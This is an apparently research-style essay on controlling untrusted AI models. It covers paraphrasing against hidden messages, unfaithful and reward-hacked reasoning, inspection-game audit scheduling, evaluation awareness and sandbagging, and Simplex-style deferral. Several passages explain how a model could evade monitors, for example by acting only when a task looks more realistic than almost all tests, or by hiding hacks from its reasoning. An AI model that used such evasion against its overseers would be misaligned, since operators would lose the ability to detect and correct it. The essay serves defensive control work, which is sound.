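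Paraphrasing errors matter even more if the untrusted model has to continue from its own paraphrased reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of flaw into the reasoning of 13 language models solving mathematical problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, though larger models coped much better. Unit conversion errors reduced the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5%. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by only 0–6%, even in the smallest models. Because the flaws were inserted deliberately, the results don't show how often a paraphraser would make such mistakes. They do suggest that changing a number is much riskier than adding unnecessary words, which is fairly safe.

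An operator could tell the paraphraser to copy all numbers and units exactly, but a message hidden in anything it copies exactly would survive. It may be better to round numbers to the precision the reader needs, which removes surplus digits without introducing random errors.

Paraphrasing also takes computing time, because a trusted model has to read and rewrite every text. If the trusted model costs a tenth as much per word as the untrusted one, paraphrasing everything adds about 10% to the bill and delays each message. An operator can save money by paraphrasing only text that could carry a signal to a recipient that might understand it, such as another untrusted model or someone outside the organization. Text that goes only to a simple program that counts errors doesn't need paraphrasing.

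Hidden messages are hardest to remove from code. A trusted model can reword or delete the comments, and an automatic formatter, which many companies already use for readability, can impose one standard layout. But the same logic can be written in many ways, so the choice among them can also carry a message, and rewording the logic risks breaking the program. If a trusted model rewrites the logic from scratch, it is effectively doing the task itself, with the loss of quality that deferral brings.

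### Reasoning that was never written

Paraphrasing can remove a hidden message from a model's chain of thought, but it can't recover something the model left out. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Exame also describes later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. By other measures, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations from some models counted as faithful. The reasoning therefore probably conceals less than the low percentages suggest.

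Training can make the omissions worse. In Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, known as reward hacking, earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

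| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run where mentions fell was small and wasn't part of any production model, and at the end its reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

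OpenAI's 2025 result on penalising suspicious reasoning was similar, but Google's case shows that a company can do this unintentionally. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning even without such penalties. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) explains that models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human text. That default could change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI later compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the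 newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The causes included the models' design, pressure to save computing time, and greater ability.

OpenAI found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes perform as well as a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing time, so operators have some choice between the two. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends measuring how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and considering the result when deciding whether to deploy the model.

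Even complete reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, and other studies have found cases where reading the reasoning helps. But if the monitor was accepting plausible excuses, paraphrasing the reasoning wouldn't help, since a good paraphrase would preserve the excuses. An operator could instead have one monitor score the actions alone and another score the actions and reasoning together, then send cases where the scores differ widely to an engineer.

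Written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A simple harmful act may not need any written planning, so operators have to catch it by monitoring what the model does.

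## What must change when the violator chooses the moment?

Engineers can't examine everything a model does, so they have to decide when to look. The schedule matters when someone breaks the rules on purpose, because a person who knows the inspector comes every Friday can wait until Saturday. It matters little for accidents. A machine that breaks down on a random day is as likely to fail on an inspection day as on any other, whether the inspector comes every Friday or picks days at random.

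A patient violator who knows a fixed inspection schedule will never be caught if the schedule leaves at least one gap. Random timing keeps the violator from knowing in advance which days are safe, but the right odds of inspecting each day are difficult to choose when the violator can see past inspections. For example, if an inspector uses the week's last visit on Monday, the violator can safely act on any later day that week.

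### Dresher's inspection game

The mathematics of this problem began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as assembly-line products or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In the standard version of the game, the inspector has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, where *m* < *n*. The violator breaks the rules at most once, sees every past inspection and knows how many remain. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the violator scores the opposite.

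Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can. In each period, both choose at the same time:

| | Violator waits | Violator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector doesn't inspect | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

Two cases need no calculation. If no inspections are left, the violator acts freely and the inspector scores −1. If there are enough inspections for every remaining period, the violator never acts and the inspector scores 0.

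In all other cases, the inspector should inspect with a probability *p* that makes waiting and acting equally attractive to the violator:

*p* · *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) + (1 − *p*) · *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Suppose one inspection and two periods remain. If the violator waits, the inspector scores −1 after inspecting and 0 after holding back, so the left side is −*p*. Solving −*p* = 2*p* − 1 gives *p* = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3.

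The three-period game uses that result. The left side becomes −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3, which equals 2*p* − 1 when *p* = 1/4, giving an average score of −1/2. In general, an inspector with one inspection and *n* periods should inspect immediately with probability 1/(*n* + 1).

Over three periods, the inspection happens in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and in the third with probability 1/2. It is twice as likely in the last period as in either earlier one because an inspection there leaves no later period for the violator to exploit.

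Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a formula for any number of inspections. For ten periods, it produces these results:

| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Inspector's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −0.82 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.64 |
| 3 | 26% | −0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.20 |

Random timing removes the days when a violator can act safely, but it can't make up for a shortage of inspections. For the company with 1,000 tasks and 20 audits a day, the formula gives an average score of −0.96, and a violator who acts on the first task has a 2% chance of being caught. That chance is no better than with simple random sampling, and far below the 47% that the ranked queue achieved against an opponent that didn't try to evade it.

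### When the violator needs several thefts

Dresher's violator acts only once. Von Stengel allows a series of violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material that are worth most when the thief finally has enough for a bomb. The game ends when the thief is caught, but the thief keeps the rewards from earlier thefts.

Suppose there are ten periods and three inspections, and the thief gains 1 for completing the job and nothing before then. If the job takes one theft, the inspector's average loss is 0.48, as in the table. If it takes five, the loss falls to 0.06, because the thief has to risk inspection five times.

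The best odds of inspecting are the same in both cases. They depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many thefts have succeeded, which a real inspector rarely would. Von Stengel proves that the best odds are independent of past thefts only if the penalty for each theft is proportional to the reward at stake.

Dividing harm into steps can therefore backfire against random inspections, even though it works well against a monitor that judges each step separately. But in the game, an inspector recognises any theft they look at. An engineer who reads one of five harmless-looking software changes may not recognise it as part of an attack, so operators would still need cumulative tests.

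The best inspection probability also depends on what happens after a violator is caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a smuggler with truckloads of toxic waste who can dump one load in the river each day. Getting caught costs the smuggler 1 per load, legal disposal costs 1/2, and the game continues after a catch. With 20 loads, 20 days and one inspection, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with 20 periods, that probability is 1/21. An operator who caught a model in deliberate sabotage would probably restrict it or stop using it, which is closer to von Stengel's version.

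### Announcing the odds in advance

In arms control, an inspector would rather nobody cheated than catch a violation, because a violation means the treaty has failed to deter. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to a random schedule, for example by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds everyone can check. Von Stengel extends this to several violations. The inspector uses the same odds as before, but the violator now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

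The violator obeys because the odds of inspection make acting and waiting equally attractive, and the inspector could make waiting better by raising those odds slightly. In an example with three periods, one inspection and one possible violation, the inspector loses 1 and the violator gains 1 if a violation is missed. If it is caught, the inspector loses 0.5 and the violator loses 1. The inspector's average loss is 0.8 without a commitment and 0.5 with one. The 0.5 is the chance that the inspection happens before the last period, which leaves the violator free to act.

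The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who expects obedience would be tempted to save the inspection for later. The commitment also stops working once the inspections run out. If the company's engineers chose tasks at random as they arrived and had used all 20 audits by mid-afternoon, tasks arriving later that day would go unaudited.

One solution is to give every task a 2% chance of being audited, regardless of how many audits have already been done. The engineers would still average 20 audits a day, but the number would range from about 11 to 29 on most days. Another solution is to hold the day's work and then draw 20 tasks at random from the full list, which keeps the number fixed but delays all of the work.

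Changes in workload create a similar gap in the ranked queue. If the model completes 2,000 tasks on a busy day and the engineers still audit 20, the chance of catching the harmful task falls from 47% to about 37%. If they can audit only five of 1,000 tasks during a holiday, it falls to about 28%. Operators can prevent this by auditing a fixed share of the work and holding back any work beyond their capacity to audit at that rate.

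### How well the game describes an AI model

Dresher's violator can see past inspections, an advantage that operators can take away from a model. If audits happen out of the model's sight and each copy starts without memory of earlier tasks, the model can't wait for the audit budget to run out. With one inspection in three periods, hiding it improves the inspector's average score from −1/2 to −1/3, and the best schedule gives each period the same chance of inspection.

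Running many copies of a model makes one harmful task hard to find among thousands, but catching one copy provides evidence against all of them, whereas catching one smuggler provides no evidence against unrelated smugglers. If 35 copies each do one harmful task, randomly auditing 2% of the work has about an even chance of finding at least one of those tasks. With 149 harmful tasks, the chance is 95%. Detection helps only if the operators can survive the harm done before the first catch.

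Cheap automated checks seem to make the game irrelevant, because a trusted model can read everything. But Dresher assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If a check finds it with probability *d*, and the violator gains 1 by escaping and loses *b* when caught, checking every task deters the violator only if

*d* × *b* > 1 − *d*.

The ranked queue includes every task and has a *d* of 0.47. With *b* = 1, as in Dresher's game, the violator still gains 0.06 on average by acting. To deter the violator, its loss from being caught would have to be at least 1.13 times its gain from escaping. Operators don't know what a model would lose by getting caught, so they can't safely rely on deterrence alone.

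Irreversible harm is the hardest case. If an audit comes after the damage and the model cares only about causing it, getting caught doesn't make the violation worth any less to the model. Von Stengel's formula excludes this case, but taken to that limit, it gives the violator the full gain unless inspections cover every period. Operators therefore need to review irreversible actions before they take effect.

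### Cars that behaved well only during tests

Even random inspection timing fails if the violator can recognise an inspection while it is happening. Such a violator doesn't need to predict inspections, because they follow the rules during each one and break them the rest of the time.

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The four-cylinder models went back to 2009, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB.

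The evidence against Volkswagen came from measuring emissions while cars were in use, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation in 2014 and found high emissions from cars with two different kinds of pollution control. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties over about 590,000 US vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

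Europe added an on-road test to its laboratory test. From September 2017, new car models had to carry portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The on-road limit was at first 2.1 times as high, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 it was 1.43 times as high for new models, or about 114. The higher limits allowed for measurement error and, at first, gave manufacturers time to adapt.

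The idea of on-road testing came before the Volkswagen scandal. An EU committee approved the first part of the procedure in May 2015, four months before the EPA's notice, because officials knew that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. Such a gap can exist without cheating, since a laboratory cycle can be gentler than real driving. The committee agreed the 2.1 multiplier in October 2015, after the scandal broke, so the scandal could have influenced the settings.

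### Can AI models tell a test from real use?

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. These are laboratory results, and the report adds that current systems don't consistently show such behaviour in deployment.

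Newer measurements suggest that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

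Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models notice a test unprompted, because the question draws attention to that possibility. This assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. The transcripts also contained misleading clues. All the judges tended to see conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

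A model that can wait may need only an imperfect ability to tell tests from real tasks. Suppose its impressions of tests and real tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, and it acts only when a task looks more realistic than 99% of tests. At the 89% level of discrimination, about 28% of real tasks would meet this threshold, and at 76%, about 9% would. The model would have many real opportunities to act, while a tester would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance that at least one looked real enough for the model to act.

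Operators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six open-weight models, whose internal calculations outsiders can inspect. In every model, a simple statistical method could use those calculations to distinguish test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would give one. A monitor that searches the written reasoning for remarks about tests could therefore miss most cases in which a model recognizes one.

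Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often a model took covert actions, but similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

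Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has nevertheless already influenced alignment test results. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Making tests look like real work

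The closest AI counterpart to an on-road test is a test that uses real tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations with users and replacing the old model's last reply with one from a new model. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones, 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

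Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original records and a copy of the code. The simulated runs fooled a judge 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the model didn't have the records and code. A judge who was guessing would be fooled 50% of the time.

Simulating deployment predicts common misbehaviour fairly well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the method with difficult prompts that had caused problems before. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But the simulation underestimated one kind of deception, in which the model used a browser as a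 calculator and presented this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

Rare misbehaviour is a more serious limitation for a control protocol. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model waited for an opportunity that arises once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Replaying old conversations may also leave clues. Li and colleagues still found traces of the original model after regenerating up to nine messages at the end of a conversation.

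Operators therefore have to keep checking after release. They can run the same measurements on real work and compare the rates, as OpenAI does. A large difference could mean that the model behaved better because it recognised the test, but a change in users or a poor simulation could also explain it. Operators can also hide realistic tests among real tasks. If the model would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping, and it can't tell tests from real opportunities, it should expect a net loss from acting once more than one in ten apparent opportunities is a test.

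### The other kind of timing attack

In cryptography, "timing attack" means working out a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it. Paul Kocher published the method in 1996. To decrypt a message *c* with RSA, a widely used encryption system, a computer calculates *c*^*d* mod *N*, where *d* is secret and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Many programs went through *d* one bit at a time and did an extra multiplication for each 1, which took slightly more or less time depending on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who had timed many known messages could guess a bit, calculate which messages should take longer if the guess was right, and compare that with the measurements.

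Kocher's paper also proposed a defence called blinding. The computer picks a random number *r* and multiplies the message by *r*^*e*, where *e* is part of the public key, before decrypting it. Because

(*c* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *c*^*d* × *r* (mod *N*),

dividing the result by *r* gives the right answer. With the toy key *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the encrypted message 26 stands for 5. If *r* is 2, the computer multiplies 26 by 2³ = 8 and gets 208, which leaves 10 after division by 33. Decrypting 10 gives 10, and dividing by 2 gives 5. The attacker knows the 26 but not the 10, so can't predict how long the calculation should take.

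Blinding slowed decryption by only about 2–10%, but many programs didn't use it because their developers generally assumed that a web server's timings were too noisy to reveal a key. In *Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a private key over a local network from a server that used OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. OpenSSL included blinding but left it off by default. After the demonstration, OpenSSL and several other libraries switched it on.

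Kocher published the defence seven years before Brumley and Boneh's 2003 demonstration led to its adoption as a common default, so dating it by its widespread use would wrongly credit them with inventing it. To defend against his own attack, Kocher had adapted a multiplication trick that David Chaum used in the 1980s to let a bank sign digital money without seeing which coin it was signing.

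## When should work pass from an untrusted system to a trusted one?

Reviewing an action before it takes effect is useful only if the operator has a good alternative when the action looks suspicious. The operator can block the work, ask the untrusted model to redo it, or defer to the trusted model, which can edit the work or take over the whole task.

Suppose the company's untrusted model does 90% of its tasks well and its trusted model would do 70% well. Each day the monitor flags the 20 most suspicious of 1,000 tasks. If all 20 are false alarms, leaving the untrusted model's work alone would give about 18 good results. The table shows what each response would give instead.

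| Response | Good results out of 20 | Other cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | Someone still needs the work | Every false alarm stops useful work |
| Redo twice | About 18 | 40 extra runs, or 4% more computing | Fails if every attempt is harmful |
| Edit | Between 14 and 18 | The trusted model's time | Any harm the trusted model overlooks stays in |
| Hand over | 14 | The trusted model's time | The task may be too hard for the trusted model |

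The company loses about four good results a day if it hands 20 tasks to the trusted model, and would lose 200 if it handed over all 1,000. The trusted model should start from the original assignment, because working from the suspicious draft could carry the harm into the new version.

### A simple program behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex design, the engineering precedent for deferral, in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, treats Simplex more generally, as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

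Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, as long as it can't tamper with the check or the slow program.

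Backups compete with the main program for effort. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 article, gives a simple model in which a program works with probability

*R* = e^(−*C*/*E*),

where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. The table below applies the model to a program with *C* = 1 and a total effort of 10. It assumes that programs fail independently and that any check of their answers is perfect.

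| How the team spends its effort | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote | 16.7% |
| Three complex programs, with a check that finds a correct answer | 1.7% |
| One complex program and one a tenth as complex, with the same check | 0.4% |

Voting does worse than a single program here because each of the three voting programs gets only a third of the effort. The simple backup does best because the same effort makes it far more reliable. Sha acknowledged that independent failures and perfect checks are hard to achieve in practice.

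### The switching rule

An aircraft's controller issues commands that nobody can check as easily as a sorted list. Sha's solution is to ask whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is often possible to answer even when nobody knows whether the command is the best one. The rule works as follows:

1. Engineers write down the machine's limits, such as its maximum engine speed. States within all the limits are admissible.
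2. They find the recovery region, the admissible states from which the simple controller can return the machine to normal without breaking a limit on the way.
3. Before each command takes effect, a decision program predicts the state it would lead to.
4. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The simple, trusted controller has to take over from the complex, untrusted one before the machine reaches a limit. Foo compares this to a car approaching a wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision program checks every half second, and the complex controller could accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the car might travel another 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1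 metres to stop. The simple controller therefore has to take over if the wall is less than about 54 metres away.

For more complicated machines, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that the simple controller always reduces until the machine reaches its target state. If the machine starts with a value below some level, the simple controller can never take it above that level. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, with limits of ±10 and ±4, and the function is

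*V* = *x*² + 4*y*².

The largest region that fits inside both limits is *V* ≤ 64, an ellipse that touches the limit on *y*. A machine at *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 is within both limits, but *V* is 85, so the simple controller should already have taken over.

The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers. The normal one is new and complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. This may restrict the normal controller very little because, according to Foo, a simple controller built for stability can usually handle a wider range of states than a complex one. Y. C. Yeh described the 777's system in 1995, so engineers were already using a simple controller to back up a complex one six years before Sha's article.

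A trusted model that takes over halfway through a task may not understand what the untrusted model has built. To help with this, the operator could require the untrusted model to write code that the trusted model can maintain, although this would lower the quality somewhat. Alternatively, the operator could restart the task from the last reviewed version.

Sha's designs addressed faults in controllers that engineers wanted to use but that were too complex to verify. These controllers could fail without being attacked. Sha also required that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt the simple controller, but an attacker can deliberately search for a way to corrupt it.

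### How Stuxnet changed Simplex

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected Siemens industrial control systems and reprogrammed the small computers that set motor speeds. In one case, it commanded a motor that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz to run at 1,410 hertz and then at 2. It also hid its changes, so operators saw normal readings.

In *S3A* (2013), Mohan, Bak, Sha and colleagues responded with the Secure System Simplex Architecture. They write that engineers had previously used Simplex mainly to help verify complex systems, whereas their design uses it against malicious software. The paper opens with Stuxnet, linking the redesign to that attack.

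Early versions of Simplex ran both controllers and the decision program on one computer, so an attacker who gained full control of it could disable all three. A later version moved the simple controller and the decision program to a separate chip. Mohan and colleagues kept that arrangement and added a check on how long the complex controller's program takes to run.

The check works because control programs are unusually regular. They run the same short calculation at fixed intervals, so added code normally changes the timing. The main computer signals the trusted chip when each calculation starts and ends, and the chip hands control to the simple controller if a calculation is too long or too short, or comes too early or too late. The chip also times the computer's idle periods so that malicious code can't run unnoticed between calculations.

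The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motorised cart keeps moving underneath it. The control program ran every 20 milliseconds. Over 100,000 runs, its normal execution times mostly fell within a band of 1,590 processor cycles, or about 0.6 microseconds, and the chip could detect any change larger than that. To imitate an intrusion, they added a loop of arithmetic to the program, and a single pass through the loop triggered the switch.

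This precision depended on favourable conditions. The researchers turned off interrupts and one of the processor's cores, but traffic between the computer and the chip still occasionally pushed the timing far outside the band. They expected purpose-built hardware to avoid such delays. They also used harmless arithmetic instead of real malware. An attacker who reproduced the normal timing would get past the new check, but the decision program would still monitor the physical machine and switch controllers if it neared the edge of the recovery region.

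Timing would reveal much less about a language model, because its running time depends on the length of its answer. But an operator can keep the monitor and its records on a computer the untrusted model can't reach. An ordinary program there could compare the files and network addresses the model used with those the task required.

### Checking the backup plan as it runs

Engineers often can't prove in advance that even the simple controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by checking each plan just before the machine uses it.

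At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a full plan that should end in a safe state, such as a drone resting on the ground. The decision program simulates the plan. If the plan is safe from start to finish, the program stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the program discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

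The machine starts with a safe plan, and the decision program replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. This guarantee depends on the decision program and on an accurate model of the machine. It doesn't require either controller to be correct, or even well-intentioned.

A decision program that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second result about usefulness. The main controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the backup always finds it, and the decision program always recognises it.

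Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, using neural networks to avoid collisions. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone; the threshold for a near collision is 500 feet. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

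In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart but sent them on long detours. Run-time checking with Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and stay closer to their intended routes, but this leaves a smaller margin if the simulation is wrong.

Time is another constraint, because a backup controller may correct a fast-moving machine's dangerous course too late. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that modern machines often have an AI-based main controller, and that existing methods for designing the backup don't set a deadline for this correction.

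For software, the nearest equivalent to a stored safe plan is the last reviewed version of a program and a tested way to restore it. An operator could let an untrusted model's change take effect only after checking that the restore still works. This protects against changes that break the program, but restoring the old version doesn't undo a data leak or recover money already transferred.

Black-Box Simplex also returns control to the main controller as soon as that controller produces a safe plan. In a test with 12 simulated robots, the decision program overruled the main controller ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets. Returning control this quickly is sensible when plans fail by accident. If an untrusted model produced ten harmful changes, its operators would want to investigate before giving it more work.

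### Repeating work and checking the workers

Resampling has a precedent in volunteer computing, where projects such as SETI@home use strangers' idle computers. Some volunteers may return false results on purpose. *Sabotage-tolerance mechanisms for volunteer computing systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) studies two main defences, voting and spot checks. The fullest account is in Sarmenta's 2001 thesis, *Volunteer Computing*.

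In voting, the project sends each task to several volunteers until *m* of them return the same answer. If each answer is bad with independent probability *φ*, and all bad answers match, the chance of accepting a bad one is

Σ C(2*m* − 1, *j*) × *φ*^*j* × (1 − *φ*)^(2*m* − 1 − *j*), for *j* from *m* to 2*m* − 1,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is the probability that bad answers would win a majority of 2*m* − 1 votes. With *m* = 2, it simplifies to 3*φ*²(1 − *φ*) + *φ*³. If 1% of answers are bad, voting cuts errors to 0.03%. If 20% are bad, it cuts them only to 10.4%, and in both cases the project has to do every task at least twice.

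Spot checks take much less computing. The project occasionally sends a volunteer a task whose answer it already knows or will verify. If the volunteer gets it wrong, the project bans the volunteer and throws out all their results. When a share *q* of tasks are checks, the project sends out 1/(1 − *q*) times as many tasks, so a rate of 10% adds about 11% more tasks.

Let *f* be the share of volunteers who are saboteurs, *s* the share of tasks on which they cheat, and *n* the number of tasks each volunteer does. A saboteur survives all the checks with probability (1 − *qs*)^*n*, and the share of accepted results that are bad is

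*s* × *f* × (1 − *qs*)^*n* / [(1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *qs*)^*n*].

With *f* = 20%, *q* = 10% and *n* = 50, saboteurs who always cheat leave only 0.13% of results bad, because the project catches nearly all of them. Saboteurs who cheat on about a fifth of their tasks do the most damage, leaving about 1.7% bad. Sarmenta showed that the error rate can never exceed

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*q* × *n* × e),

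which is 1.8% in this example. Giving each volunteer more tasks lowers this limit. If the project then applies voting with *m* = 2 to the remaining 1.7%, the error rate falls to about 0.08%.

These results depend on the ban. If a saboteur can return under a new name after every *l* tasks, the limit is approximately *f*/(*ql*). With *l* = 10, the limit is 20%, so the checks may achieve nothing. This is less of a problem for an operator of AI models, because every copy of a model is the same model and the operator knows which one is running.

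Sarmenta's most efficient method adjusts how often it repeats a task to the volunteers' records. The project estimates the probability that an answer is right from how many checks the volunteer has passed and how many others agree, and repeats the task until that probability is high enough. For example, if two volunteers with estimated reliabilities of 96.7% return the same answer, the estimated probability that it is right rises to about 99.9%. *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compared the methods when 20% of volunteers were saboteurs and the target was one error in a million. Plain voting would have required more than 32 times the original work, while the adjusted method needed about three times.

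In the thesis, Sarmenta also points out that a saboteur could behave well until the project trusts its answers and then start cheating. Sarmenta's proposed remedies include checking more often towards the end of a job and limiting how much past checks count towards trust. The case where saboteurs agree on when to cheat was left for later.

Throwing out a caught worker's past results is harder when the worker is an AI model. A volunteer project can hold all results until a batch is complete, but the company's software changes go into use every day. If the company caught its model after a month, it would have 30,000 earlier tasks to reconsider, which would take its engineers about four years at 20 audits a day. It would instead have to restore an old version of its software or have the trusted model redo much of the work.

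### When three attempts are no better than one

Suppose an untrusted model's attempt at a task is bad with probability 0.3. If attempts are independent, three in a row are all bad with probability

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.

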